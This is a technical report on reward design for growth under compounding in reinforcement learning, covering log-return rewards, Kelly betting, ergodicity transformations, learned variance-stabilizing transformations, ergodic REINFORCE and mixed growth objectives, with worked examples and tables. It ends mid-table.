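Baumann and colleagues don't discuss this shortfall, but one likely reason is that the difference between stakes is hard to detect. Raising the stake from 0.10 to 0.25 adds about 0.0022 to the expected reward per round, while each round's reward at the higher stake is either 0.118 or −0.105. They report that some agents with log-return rewards got stuck at a stake of zero. Such an agent keeps its 100 units, which is still much more than the typical raw-reward agent ends up with.

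Betting too little is safer than betting too much. Stakes of 0.10 and 0.40 have the same growth rate, about 0.40% a round, but an agent that stakes 0.10 has a 99.7% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds, compared with about 77% for one that stakes 0.40. At the Kelly fraction, the chance is about 96%.

The exact figures come from one trained policy for each reward. Baumann and colleagues say the figures vary between training runs, although the log-return reward consistently did better. The experiment is good evidence that PPO can learn to avoid ruinous stakes from a log-return reward, but much weaker evidence that it can find the growth-optimal stake.

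### When the two rewards favour different actions

Final wealth and its logarithm rise and fall together in any single run. When outcomes are random, however, maximizing expected wealth does not necessarily maximize expected log wealth, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

Baier and colleagues give a small example. An agent chooses once between two actions. One action multiplies its wealth by 4 for certain. The other leads to a state that doubles its wealth on every visit, and after each visit the agent leaves with probability 3/5 or stays for another doubling with probability 2/5. The expected factor for this risky action is

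$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^i\cdot\tfrac35\left(\tfrac25\right)^{i-1}=\tfrac65\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac45\right)^{j}=6 .$$

An agent that maximizes expected wealth therefore takes the risky action, since its expected factor of 6 is more than the certain factor of 4. Measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2), the certain action is worth 2 and the risky action is worth the expected number of visits, 5/3, so an agent that maximizes expected log wealth takes the certain action.

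The risky action multiplies wealth by 2 in 60% of cases and by 4 in another 24%. It beats the certain action only in the remaining 16%. If the agent faces the same choice ten times and the results compound, the certain action multiplies its wealth by about 1.05 million. The risky action multiplies it by a median of about 65,500 and a mean of about 60 million.

In the ten-fold version, the growth argument is a clear reason to choose the certain action, and it becomes stronger the longer the game lasts. But in the example itself, the agent chooses only once, so there is no long run in which the growth rate would become apparent. An agent that prefers the logarithm there needs some other reason, such as valuing each extra unit less as it gets richer.

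### Log-return rewards in trading

The log-return reward suits trading programs because their wealth is observable and traders usually reinvest it. Moody and Saffell distinguished additive from multiplicative dynamics in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998). They recommended adding up profits if each trade is for a fixed number of shares, and multiplying if each trade invests a fixed fraction of accumulated wealth.

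However, they used the *Sharpe ratio* as the reward instead of log return. This is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Since the ratio describes a whole series of trades, they derived a *differential Sharpe ratio*, which estimates how much the latest trade changes a running version of it. They trained a system with this reward to switch between American stocks and treasury bills. In a simulation covering 1970 to 1994, it reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the stocks. Moody, Wu and colleagues (1998) also found, in *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios*, that this reward gave more consistent results than maximizing profit.

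The differential Sharpe ratio only approximates the Sharpe ratio. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that the Sharpe ratio isn't a sum of rewards, so an agent trained on the approximation may learn a policy that does not maximize the ratio itself. Log returns do not have this problem, because they add up exactly to log growth.

Maximizing the Sharpe ratio also doesn't determine how much to bet. In the coin toss, a stake of $F$ has a mean gain of $0.05F$ and a standard deviation of $0.45F$, so the ratio is 1/9 for every stake above zero, including both the Kelly fraction and a ruinous stake of 1.

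*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem* (Jiang, Xu and Liang, 2017) used the average log return after trading fees as its agent's reward. The agent divided its money among 12 cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, and could change the division every 30 minutes. In tests on past prices, it multiplied its money at least fourfold in 50 days, even with a fee of 0.25% per trade.

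They presented the logarithm as a convenience and did not appeal to ergodicity. They wanted to maximize the portfolio's final value, which they noted is equivalent to maximizing the average log return because the agent controls neither its starting money nor the length of the run. Dividing by the length made runs of different lengths comparable, so they could train on short stretches of price history. The equivalence holds for one fixed history but breaks down when an agent averages over many possible histories, as the example from Baier and colleagues shows. Training on randomly chosen stretches involves such an average, so the choice of the logarithm affected what their agent learned.

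Trading researchers still use several rewards. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses the log return after costs and calls it standard practice in financial modelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses the differential Sharpe ratio, on the grounds that most portfolio managers care about returns adjusted for risk. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the raw change in portfolio value. They handled crashes separately, by having the agent sell all its stocks when an index of market turbulence rises too high.

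Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, compared three rewards: the log return, the differential Sharpe ratio, and a differential *downside deviation ratio*, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only losses as risk. Their agents managed a portfolio of the 200 largest American stocks, with a test period from 2000 to 2020. They trained the agents with PPO and with DDPG, another common algorithm for continuous actions.

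| Reward | Compound return, PPO | Sharpe ratio, PPO | Compound return, DDPG | Sharpe ratio, DDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log return | 24.6% | 0.94 | 6.3% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.3% | 0.41 | −0.9% | 0.03 |
| Differential downside deviation ratio | 22.6% | 0.85 | 8.2% | 0.62 |

The log return produced the best agent with PPO, but with DDPG the downside deviation ratio did better on both measures. Liu and Yang nevertheless conclude that the log return always produced the best agent. The differential Sharpe ratio came last with both algorithms, even when they judged the agents by their Sharpe ratios. Liu and Yang attribute the success of the log return to the inputs of their neural network, which were similar to returns. All of these results come from a single period of market history.

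The comparison leaves out the raw change in wealth, so it cannot show whether the logarithm protects trading agents from the kind of ruin seen in the coin toss. Agents need more protection when volatility is higher. A stock portfolio that fluctuates by 20% a year loses about 2 percentage points of yearly growth to volatility (half the variance). For a cryptocurrency that fluctuates by 80% a year, the loss is about 32 points, which could easily turn a positive average gain into long-run decline.

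### Language models as bettors

More recently, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applied the log-return reward to language models. In its simulation, a model bets on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using past data and real bookmakers' odds. The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. Grady and colleagues instructed existing models to maximize long-term growth but did not train them on this reward.

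Each of the five models played the season five times, and all lost money on average. The mean loss ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs lost everything. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled rule for its stakes. In 7 runs, which may overlap with those 9, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended after the model accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

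Better stakes alone would not have made these models profitable, because their probability estimates were worse than the bookmakers'. For an agent that sizes its bets by its own estimates at fair odds, Grady and colleagues give the expected log growth per bet as

$$g=D(p^*\,\|\,q)-D(p^*\,\|\,p),$$

where $p^*$ stands for the true probabilities, $q$ for those implied by the odds, and $p$ for the agent's own. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of estimates is from the truth. Growth is positive only if the agent's estimates are closer to the truth than the market's. Suppose that a team has a 60% chance of winning, while the odds imply 50% and the agent believes 70%. The agent is right that the team is undervalued, but it stakes 40% of its money when it should stake 20%, and its wealth shrinks by about 0.2% per bet in the long run.

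The benchmark also shows why researchers find pure log rewards awkward. Three of the five models lost everything in at least one run, so their average log-return reward is minus infinity and cannot be used to rank them. Grady and colleagues instead rank the models by average final bankroll, which can hide ruin in individual runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average of 34% of its money, although it lost everything in at least one of its five runs.

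The same problem arises in training. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as a team of up to nine agents that share one reward. For tasks such as maximizing wealth, they replaced the log-return reward with a bounded version. The algorithm makes several attempts at the same task and strengthens the behaviour in each attempt according to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than the rest of the group. If $R_i$ is the log return of attempt $i$ and there are $K$ attempts, the advantage is

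$$A_i=\frac1\beta\left[\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac1K\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}-1\right].$$

Since $e^{R_i}$ is the factor by which wealth grew, this formula compares wealth raised to the power $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it becomes a comparison of log returns, as in Kelly's rule. At $\beta=1$ it compares wealth itself. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta=0.2582$. With this value, an attempt that multiplies its money by 16 counts about twice as much as one that breaks even, and the advantage of a ruined attempt is never below −3.87.

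An agent that fully maximized this objective in the coin toss would stake about 34% of its wealth, according to a calculation made for this report. Its wealth would grow by 0.55% a round, not far below the 0.62% from staking the Kelly fraction. But because the penalty is limited, the agent would also accept a 1% chance of losing everything in exchange for a gain of about 4% the rest of the time. An agent with the unbounded log-return reward would refuse that bet however large the gain. An agent that kept accepting it would eventually lose everything with probability one.

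## How can an agent find the right transformation when the dynamics are unknown?

The log-return reward suits the coin toss, where wealth compounds, but it can mislead an agent whose return grows in some other way. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows how to derive a suitable transformation from known dynamics. Baumann and colleagues built on this by estimating the transformation from returns the agent has already collected. Their method worked in the coin toss, but it checks only part of what the theory requires, and it can rank policies wrongly if the agent relearns the transformation in every episode.

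### Deriving the transformation from known dynamics

Peters and Adamou start from the criterion that a person should choose whichever of two options is almost certain to leave them richer if they wait long enough. If $h$ is an increasing function of wealth, the option with more wealth also has the higher value of $h$, so comparing either quantity gives the same choice. The advantage of $h$ is that one can choose it so that its growth per step settles at a fixed number, whereas wealth itself has no useful number of this kind under compounding.

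If the changes in $h$ are independent and identically distributed, their average over many steps of one run converges to their average over many runs. A function of the return with this property is called an *ergodicity transformation*.

To find it, Peters and Adamou describe wealth, or here the return $R$, by an equation for its change over a very short time $dt$:

$$dR=a(R)\,dt+b(R)\,dZ .$$

The *drift* $a(R)$ is the expected change per unit of time, and the *noise* $b(R)$ sets the size of the random part. Both may depend on the current return. $dZ$ is a random shock with mean 0 and variance $dt$. The aim is a function $h$ whose drift $\mu$ and noise $\sigma$ are the same at every return:

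$$dh=\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dZ .$$

Ordinary calculus would give the change in $h$ as its slope times the change in $R$. This isn't enough for a random quantity, because equal steps up and down do not cancel on a curve. For example, a return that rises or falls by 10% with equal probability has no drift. But its logarithm changes by either 0.0953 or −0.1054, which averages about −0.005, or minus half the variance. *Itô's lemma* is the general rule for this correction:

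$$dh=\left(a\,h'+\tfrac12 b^2h''\right)dt+b\,h'\,dZ .$$

The extra term contains $h''$, which measures how sharply $h$ bends. It does not vanish over short times because a shock is typically about $\sqrt{dt}$ in size, so its square is about as large as $dt$.

The noise in $h$ is constant if $b\,h'=\sigma$, which gives

$$h'(R)=\frac{\sigma}{b(R)} .$$

So $h$ must be flat where the return fluctuates a lot and steep where it fluctuates little. This already determines $h$, apart from its scale and an added constant. The drift then has to come out constant as well. Substituting $h'=\sigma/b$ and $h''=-\sigma b'/b^2$ into the drift term and setting it equal to $\mu$ gives the condition

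$$a(R)=\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,b(R)+\tfrac12\,b(R)\,b'(R).$$

Peters and Adamou show that such a transformation exists if and only if the drift and noise satisfy this equation for some constants $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Compounding satisfies the condition because its drift and noise are both proportional to the return. With $a=mR$ and $b=sR$, the last term is $\tfrac12s^2R$, so every term is a multiple of $R$. Choosing $\sigma=s$ gives $h'=1/R$, so $h$ is the logarithm, and $h(R)$ has drift $\mu=m-\tfrac12s^2$. This is the earlier rule that volatility lowers the growth rate by half the variance.

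The table below applies the same steps to other kinds of noise. In each row, $c$ can be any constant.

| Noise $b(R)$ | Transformation $h(R)$ | Drift that the condition allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s$ | $R$ | $c$ |
| $s\sqrt R$ | $\sqrt R$ | $c\sqrt R+\tfrac14s^2$ |
| $sR$ | $\ln R$ | $cR$ |
| $sR^2$ | $-1/R$ | $cR^2+s^2R^3$ |

The first row is the additive game, which needs no transformation. Peters and Adamou also give an example in which the noise shrinks as wealth grows and the right transformation is an exponential.

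The derivation assumes that the return changes continuously, but in the coin toss it jumps. The logarithm still works there because each toss changes log wealth by one of two fixed amounts, independently of earlier tosses.

### When no transformation exists

The condition is strict, and some ordinary processes violate it. Suppose an agent has investments that compound and also receives a fixed income of 5 units per step. The noise is proportional to its wealth, so the logarithm is the only candidate transformation. If the investments alone have a long-run growth rate of 1% per step, the drift of log wealth is 6% when the agent has 100 units but only 1.05% when it has 10,000. Because the drift changes with wealth, no exact transformation exists.

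This does little harm, because the income matters less as the agent gets richer, and the growth of log wealth settles at 1%. The general definition in the 2026 revision of Peters and Adamou's paper allows for such temporary effects, although the exact condition still excludes them.

No choice of $h$ works for a quantity that keeps returning to a fixed level, because the long-run average change in any function of that quantity is zero. For example, the water level in a well-controlled tank may have constant noise, so $h$ would have to be linear, but the drift points upwards when the level is low and downwards when it is high. Since there is no growth to maximize, the designer should instead reward the controller for keeping the level near the target.

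Some ordinary processes have no transformation, such as a controlled water tank or savings with a regular income. Peters and Adamou called processes without one "likely to be pathological" in the original version of their paper, but the revised version no longer contains the remark.

The failure is more serious when chance affects the timing of rewards. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) examines lotteries that pay a fixed amount at a random date. Suppose a lottery pays 100 dollars after either one year or three years, with equal probability. Half of the players earn 100 dollars a year and half earn about 33, so the average over players is about 67 dollars a year. But a player who enters one lottery after another waits an average of two years per payment, and therefore earns 50 dollars a year in the long run. The two averages differ even though the payments add up rather than compound,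 which means that the appropriate function of wealth is wealth itself. Any agent whose tasks take a random amount of time can solve this problem by dividing its total reward by the total time, but not by transforming its wealth.

Some transformations satisfy the condition but still cause trouble because their values are bounded. In the last row of the table, $-1/R$ cannot exceed 0. If an agent starts with $R=1$ and $h$ grows by 0.1 per step, $h$ will reach 0 after about ten steps, when the return would have to be infinite. The original paper therefore required $h$ to be unbounded. The revision allows a lower bound, and its main example keeps only the runs that never reach it. This would be dangerous for a learning agent because the excluded runs are those in which wealth falls without limit.

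### Estimating the transformation from data

An agent in a new environment knows neither $a(R)$ nor $b(R)$. Baumann's *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning* describes deriving the transformation mathematically as intractable for robots and complex games, so the agent has to learn it.

The method that Baumann and colleagues propose uses a standard statistical tool, the *variance-stabilizing transformation*. Let $v(R)$ be the variance of the next change in the return when the current return is $R$. A small change $\Delta R$ alters $h$ by about $h'(R)\,\Delta R$, which has a variance of about $h'(R)^2\,v(R)$. This variance equals 1 at every return if

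$$h(R)=\int^{R}\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}} .$$

Over short times $v$ is proportional to $b^2$, so this is the same rule as $h'=\sigma/b$. The agent therefore only needs to estimate how strongly the return fluctuates at different levels, which it does as follows:

1. Run a policy and record the return after every step.
2. For each step, calculate the logarithm of the squared change in the return, and plot it against the return before the change.
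3. Draw a smooth curve $\ell(R)$ through the points with LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing). At each return, LOESS fits a simple line or curve to the nearby points and gives the closest ones the most weight.
4. Calculate $e^{-\ell(R)/2}$, which estimates $1/\sqrt{v(R)}$, and integrate it to get $h$.
5. Train the agent with the change in $h(R)$ at each step as its reward.

Baumann and colleagues take logarithms in the second step so that the estimated variance is always positive. They also square the whole change without first subtracting its mean, because the mean may depend on the return and would then require a second estimate. They argue that the mean square is approximately proportional to the variance, and that a constant factor doesn't matter because it only rescales $h$. But their argument assumes that a transformation with independent, identically distributed changes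 exists.

In the coin toss with everything at stake, the squared change is $0.25R^2$ after heads and $0.16R^2$ after tails. The average of the two logarithms is $\ell(R)=\ln(0.2R^2)$, and so

$$h(R)=\int^R\frac{du}{\sqrt{0.2}\,u}\approx2.24\ln R .$$

The resulting transformation is the logarithm multiplied by a constant. Heads now gives a reward of 0.91 and tails −1.14, however rich the agent is.

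The square root arises when many small, independent events add up. Imagine a colony of $R$ cells, each of which either divides or dies at every step with equal probability. Each cell adds 1 to the variance, so $v(R)=R$ and

$$h(R)=\int^R\frac{du}{\sqrt u}=2\sqrt R .$$

A colony of 100 cells typically gains or loses about 10 cells per step, and a colony of 10,000 about 100. A gain of this size raises $h$ from 20 to 20.98 in the small colony and from 200 to 200.998 in the large one, so both changes are worth about 1. (Smoothing logarithms would also multiply $h$ by a constant here.)

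### The coin toss with a learned transformation

Baumann and colleagues collected a single run of the coin toss in which the agent always bet everything. They learned $h$ from this run and then trained an agent with PPO, using changes in $h$ as the reward. In the same test as before, with 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, the median final wealth was 17,517 and the mean was 956,884.

Both figures are much better than those of the agent trained with the exact logarithm, whose median was 5,645. If the new agent always bet the same fraction, its median would correspond to a stake of about 0.15 and its mean to about 0.18, according to a calculation made for this report. Both stakes are closer to the Kelly fraction of 0.25 than the earlier agent's stake of about 0.10.

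The logarithm is exactly right for this game, and these results are not evidence that a learned transformation is better. Each result comes from only one trained policy. Multiplying all rewards by a constant can affect how well an algorithm learns, even though it does not change which policy is best.

Learning from one run was enough because the typical change in wealth in this game is proportional to $FR$ for any stake $F$, so the right transformation is always the logarithm. The agent could therefore learn $h$ while betting everything and use it to judge much smaller stakes. In many tasks, however, changing the policy would also change how the fluctuations depend on the return.

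The data used to learn $h$ may also cover too narrow a range of returns. A player who starts with 100 units and always bets everything has less than an 8% chance of ever reaching 17,517. The run used to learn $h$ therefore probably contained no returns as high as those that half of the trained agents ended with, so $h$ had to be extrapolated. That happened to work in this game, but it would be risky if the dynamics changed at high returns.

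### Constant variance without constant drift

The method makes the fluctuations in $h$ equally large at every return. It does not check the drift condition, so the growth of $h$ may still depend on the return.

The colony of cells shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that each cell now divides with probability 50.5% and dies with probability 49.5%. The colony grows by an average of 1% per step, while the variance is still almost exactly $R$. The variance-stabilizing transformation is therefore still $2\sqrt R$. By Itô's lemma, its expected change per step is

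$$0.01\sqrt R-\frac{1}{4\sqrt R},$$

which is 0.075 for 100 cells, about 1 for 10,000 cells and about 10 for a million. As the colony grows, this average keeps rising, so it cannot serve as a growth rate. The logarithm does the opposite. Its fluctuations shrink as the colony grows, but its expected change settles at 1% per step. For an agent that wants to maximize long-run growth, settled drift is more important than constant variance.

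Baumann and colleagues use the mean square instead of the variance, which happens to avoid the worst of this problem. In the growing colony, the mean square is about $R+0.0001R^2$. The second term dominates above 10,000 cells, and $h$ gradually turns into $100\ln R$, so growth of 1% per step earns a reward of 1. For a colony that grows by 2% per step, the same procedure gives $50\ln R$ at large sizes, and the reward is again 1. The logarithmic shape of $h$ is right, but the faster-growing colony no longer gets a higher reward.

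### Ergodic REINFORCE

In the coin toss, Baumann and colleagues learned $h$ once and then kept it. For tasks in which the right transformation may depend on the policy, they propose *ergodic REINFORCE*, which relearns $h$ in every episode. It is based on REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE plays a whole episode and then adjusts the probabilities of the actions it took, according to how well the episode went. The six lines of the ergodic version do the following:

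1. Repeat the remaining lines for each training episode.
2. Play an episode with the current policy and record the return after every step.
3. Smooth the logarithms of the squared changes with LOESS.
4. Integrate the result to get $h$.
5. Calculate the average change in $h$ per step.
6. Use this average to update the policy.

The fourth line contains an error in the published pseudocode. With $\mu^2$ for the smoothed mean square, $K$ for the number of steps and $\kappa$ for a time step, it reads

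$$h(t_k)\leftarrow\int_0^K\exp\left(\mu^2(\kappa)\right)d\kappa ,$$

whereas the definition of a variance-stabilizing transformation requires

$$h(R)=\int^R\exp\left(-\tfrac12\ln\mu^2(u)\right)du .$$

The printed formula integrates over time instead of over the return, and its limits are the same at every step, so $h$ would never change. It also lacks the factor of $-\tfrac12$ and the logarithm needed to make the slope of $h$ equal the inverse square root of the mean square.

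These are almost certainly misprints. Even with the limits and the logarithm corrected, omitting the factor of $-\tfrac12$ would make the slope of $h$ proportional to $R^2$ in the coin toss, and $h$ proportional to $R^3$. The expected value of $R^3$ grows by 80% per round when the agent bets everything, so the agent would have an even stronger incentive to bet everything than with plain wealth. The agent in the coin-toss experiment instead learned to make modest bets, as expected from the correct definition. Baumann and colleagues have published Python code for the transformation and the coin toss, but anyone who programs the REINFORCE version from the printed lines would need to replace the fourth line with the definition.

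In the fifth line, all the intermediate values of $h$ cancel, as they did with the logarithm. What remains is

$$\tilde r=\frac{h(R_K)-h(R_0)}{K},$$

where $R_0$ and $R_K$ are the first and last returns. This single number is the score for the whole episode.

### Scores that are not comparable

An ergodicity transformation is determined only up to scale, since if $h$ has constant drift and noise, so does $2h$. The scale doesn't matter as long as the agent judges all policies with the same function, as in Peters and Adamou's theory, which applies one $h$ to both options being compared. Ergodic REINFORCE instead calculates a new $h$ from each episode and scales it so that the fluctuations in that episode have a size of about 1. The score therefore measures growth relative to volatility rather than growth alone.

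In the coin toss, an agent that bets a fraction $F$ in every round would learn $h(R)=\ln R/(0.447F)$ from a long episode. Dividing by $F$ favours small stakes. The table below, calculated for this report, compares the scores from these stake-specific transformations with those from a single $h$ learned at full stake.

| Stake | Growth rate per round | Score with one fixed $h$ | Score with $h$ relearned |
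| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| 0.10 | 0.40% | 0.009 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.62% | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.3% | −0.118 | −0.118 |

The Kelly fraction of 0.25 has the highest score when $h$ is fixed. If $h$ is relearned, the score keeps rising as the stake gets smaller, so an agent that fully maximized it would bet almost nothing, avoiding ruin but hardly growing its wealth. Baumann and colleagues report that ergodic REINFORCE does better than ordinary REINFORCE at balancing a pole and controlling a robot arm, but they do not report testing it on the coin toss, where this bias would be easy to see.

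The same problem can occur without any compounding. If one policy earns either 1 or 3 points per step and another earns either 10 or 30, both have the same score, because the second policy's $h$ is ten times flatter. In a task that gives exactly 1 point per step until the agent fails, every squared change is 1 and $h$ is the return. If $K$ is the number of steps the agent survived, the score is 1 whether it failed after 10 steps or after 100. The score increases with survival time only if $K$ is the maximum length of the episode.

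One remedy is to learn $h$ once and keep it. Another is to rescale each new $h$ so that it has the same slope at the starting return. In the coin toss, setting the slope to 1 at 100 units would make $h$ equal to $100\ln R$ for every stake, and the Kelly fraction would again be the best stake.

Rescaling is not enough if the policies need differently shaped transformations. Suppose one policy adds an average of 5 units per step and another makes the return grow by 1% per step. No scale makes 5 units comparable with 1%. Under Peters and Adamou's original criterion, the compounding policy is still better because it is almost certain to be ahead eventually, but the agent cannot tell this from the two scores.

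### Rare losses, missing information and whole runs

Smoothing the logarithms of squared changes also gives too little weight to rare, large losses. Suppose that at some level of return, the agent gains 1 point in 99% of steps and loses 100 points in the other 1%. The mean squared change is about 101, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a squared change of only about 1.1, because the logarithm turns the rare value of 10,000 into 9.2. The method would underestimate the mean square by a factor of about 92, making $h$ nearly ten times too steep at this level. The coin toss doesn't have this problem because heads and tails are equally likely and the two changes are of similar size.

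The agent may also see no disasters. A run of 100 steps with a 1% risk of disaster per step has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimated variance would then be far too low with any kind of smoothing. Steps without reward cause a more practical problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Most steps are like this in tasks that give a reward only at the end. A programmer has to leave these steps out or add a small constant to every squared change, and the choice affects $h$.

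The transformation depends only on the return, although two agents with the same return may face very different risks. Baumann and colleagues suggest that in complex environments it should also vary with the agent's state and actions. This would need care, because the transformed rewards could then add up to a gain even when the return falls. Suppose a delivery robot's points count in full on a quiet street, but only a tenth as much on a busy one, where its earnings fluctuate more. If the robot gains 5 points on the quiet street and loses 10 on the busy one, its transformed rewards add up to $5-1=4$, although its return has fallen by 5. This cannot happen with a single function of the return, because the transformed rewards always add up to the change in $h$ from the first return to the last.

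The agent also needs a whole run of returns before it can estimate $h$. That suits REINFORCE, which updates its policy only after an episode ends, but many algorithms learn after every step, before the run is complete. Baumann and colleagues note that their method learns the transformation separately from the policy. Learning both together would be harder, because each policy update may change the dynamics from which the agent estimates $h$.

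## Can a growth term be added to the usual objective?

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, propose a method that needs neither a transformation nor a complete run. They keep the expected return in the objective and add the growth rate, which the agent estimates from its last few rewards. The policy should maximize

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_\pi+\lambda\,G^\pi_\infty ,$$

where $J_\pi$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$, $G^\pi_\infty$ is its time-average growth rate, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ this is the usual discounted objective, and at $\lambda=1$ only growth counts.

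### What the mixture rewards

Expected return is measured in units of reward, while a growth rate is a small fraction per step. In the coin toss with $\gamma=0.9$, the expected discounted total is about 91 units for betting everything and 14 for the Kelly fraction, but their growth rates differ by only 0.059. By this report's calculation, the mixture ranks the Kelly fraction above betting everything only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.9992. If the agent counted its wealth in hundredths of a unit, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.99999, so $\lambda=0.5$ does not mean that return and growth matter equally.

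Timing causes another problem, which researchers already knew from an older mixed objective. In *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992), Krass, Filar and Sinha combined discounted reward with long-run average reward and found that an optimal policy might not exist. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, review later work in which near-optimal policies maximize the discounted part until some fixed time and then switch to the long-run part. Switching later does not lower the long-run average, because rewards from any finite initial period do not affect it.

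The same is true of a growth rate. An agent could bet everything for 100 rounds and then bet the Kelly fraction forever. Its growth rate would be 0.62% a round, the same as if it had bet the Kelly fraction from the start, and its expected discounted return would be higher. Waiting one more round before switching would improve the objective again, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. But after the first 100 rounds, the median agent would have only 0.52 units left of its initial 100. The objective does not penalize this plan, although Sheng and Baumann consider only policies that depend on the current state, so an agent that cannot observe the time or its wealth could not follow it.

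### Growth when conditions change

Sheng and Baumann derive the growth rate for returns that compound at a rate that depends on the state. In state $i$, the return has an average percentage gain of $\mu_i$ per unit of time (its drift) and a volatility of $\sigma_i$. If the agent spends a long-run share $d_i$ of its time in that state, the growth rate is

$$\bar g=\sum_i d_i\left(\mu_i-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}\right).$$

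The proof uses logarithms. While the agent is in state $i$, its log return drifts by $\mu_i-\sigma_i^2/2$ per unit of time. Over a long run, the average drift weights each state's drift by the fraction of time spent there. The random shocks add up too slowly to affect this average, as in the random walk with rewards of +1 and −1.

Shao (2016), in *Ergodicity and first passage probability of regime-switching geometric Brownian motions*, had already proved this for share prices that alternate between bull and bear markets. With probability one, wealth grows without limit if the sum is positive and shrinks to zero if it is negative. (Sheng and Baumann go on to use $\bar g$ for the geometric mean of the growth factors as well, but that is $e^{\bar g}$. A growth rate of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of about 1.01.)

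Suppose an investment has a calm state with a drift of 4% and a volatility of 10%, and a turbulent state with a drift of 6% and a volatility of 50%. Log wealth then grows by $0.04-0.005=3.5\%$ per unit of time in the calm state and by $0.06-0.125=-6.5\%$ in the turbulent one. The table, calculated for this report, compares two policies. Under the cautious policy, the investment enters the turbulent state at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and leaves it at a rate of 0.3. Under the bold policy, both rates are 0.3. The last column uses Shao's formula for the growth of the expected value.

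| Policy | Time in turbulent state | Time-average growth rate | Growth rate of expected wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 25% | 1.0% | 4.52% |
| Bold | 50% | −1.5% | 5.02% |

An agent that maximizes expected wealth over a long period prefers the bold policy, which eventually ruins it. Wealth grows in the long run only if the agent spends less than 35% of its time in the turbulent state.

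### A guarantee that assumes the answer

Sheng and Baumann turn the objective into an algorithm using *Q-learning*. A *Q-value* $q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The *Bellman operator* improves a table of estimated Q-values by replacing each entry with the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next state. If an action earns 2 points and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10, the first action's new estimate at $\gamma=0.9$ is $2+0.9\times10=11$. Q-learning calculates the new value from sampled experience and moves each estimate only part of the way toward it. *Multi-step* Q-learning adds up $N$ rewards before using an estimate for the state reached.

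The $N$-step operator is a *contraction*. If two tables differ by at most 10 points anywhere, they differ by at most $10\gamma^N$ after one application, which is 5.9 points for $\gamma=0.9$ and $N=5$. Repeated application therefore leads to the same table from any starting point. Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023), in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, state this result for ordinary rewards. Sheng and Baumann prove it for an operator that replaces each reward with

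$$(1-\lambda)\,r(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,\lambda\,G_\infty(s,a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discounted bonuses add up to $\lambda G_\infty$ over an endless run.

The proof treats $G_\infty$ as known and sets it to the growth rate of the best policy, which the agent is still trying to find. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A policy's long-run growth rate then does not depend on where it starts or on its first action, so the bonus is the same for every state and action. Adding the same number to every reward raises all Q-values equally and leaves their order unchanged. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the operator therefore leads to the policy with the highest ordinary discounted return, even if another policy has a higher growth rate. At $\lambda=1$, all actions have the same Q-value, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

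The guarantee also applies only to a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Large problems need an approximation such as a neural network, and Q-learning can then fail even when every reward is zero. Carvalho and colleagues test one such example, in which the estimates from one-step Q-learning with a simple linear approximation grow without limit. The estimates converge when the algorithm looks four steps ahead.

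### A root of a sum

In practice the agent doesn't know its growth rate and has to estimate it. If wealth goes from $W_t$ to $W_{t+N}$ in $N$ steps, the geometric mean of its growth factors is $(W_{t+N}/W_t)^{1/N}$. Sheng and Baumann reject this ratio for general use because returns can be negative. A return that falls from −10 to −20 has a ratio of 2, which looks like growth. Their *modified geometric mean* uses the rewards in a window of $N$ steps:

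$$\hat R_t=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}r_{t+i},\qquad \hat G_t=\operatorname{sgn}(\hat R_t)\,|\hat R_t|^{1/N}.$$

So the agent adds up the rewards, takes the $N$th root of the absolute value and restores the sign. It gives the window a score of $(1-\lambda)$ times its discounted rewards plus $\lambda(1-\gamma^N)\hat G_t$. Then it adds $\gamma^N$ times the best Q-value at the end of the window, and moves its old estimate towards the total. (The printed algorithm omits the factor $\gamma^N$ before that Q-value, although the operator requires it.)

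The table below, calculated here, compares this estimator with the true geometric mean for windows of two steps.

| Wealth | Rewards | Sum | Modified geometric mean | True geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
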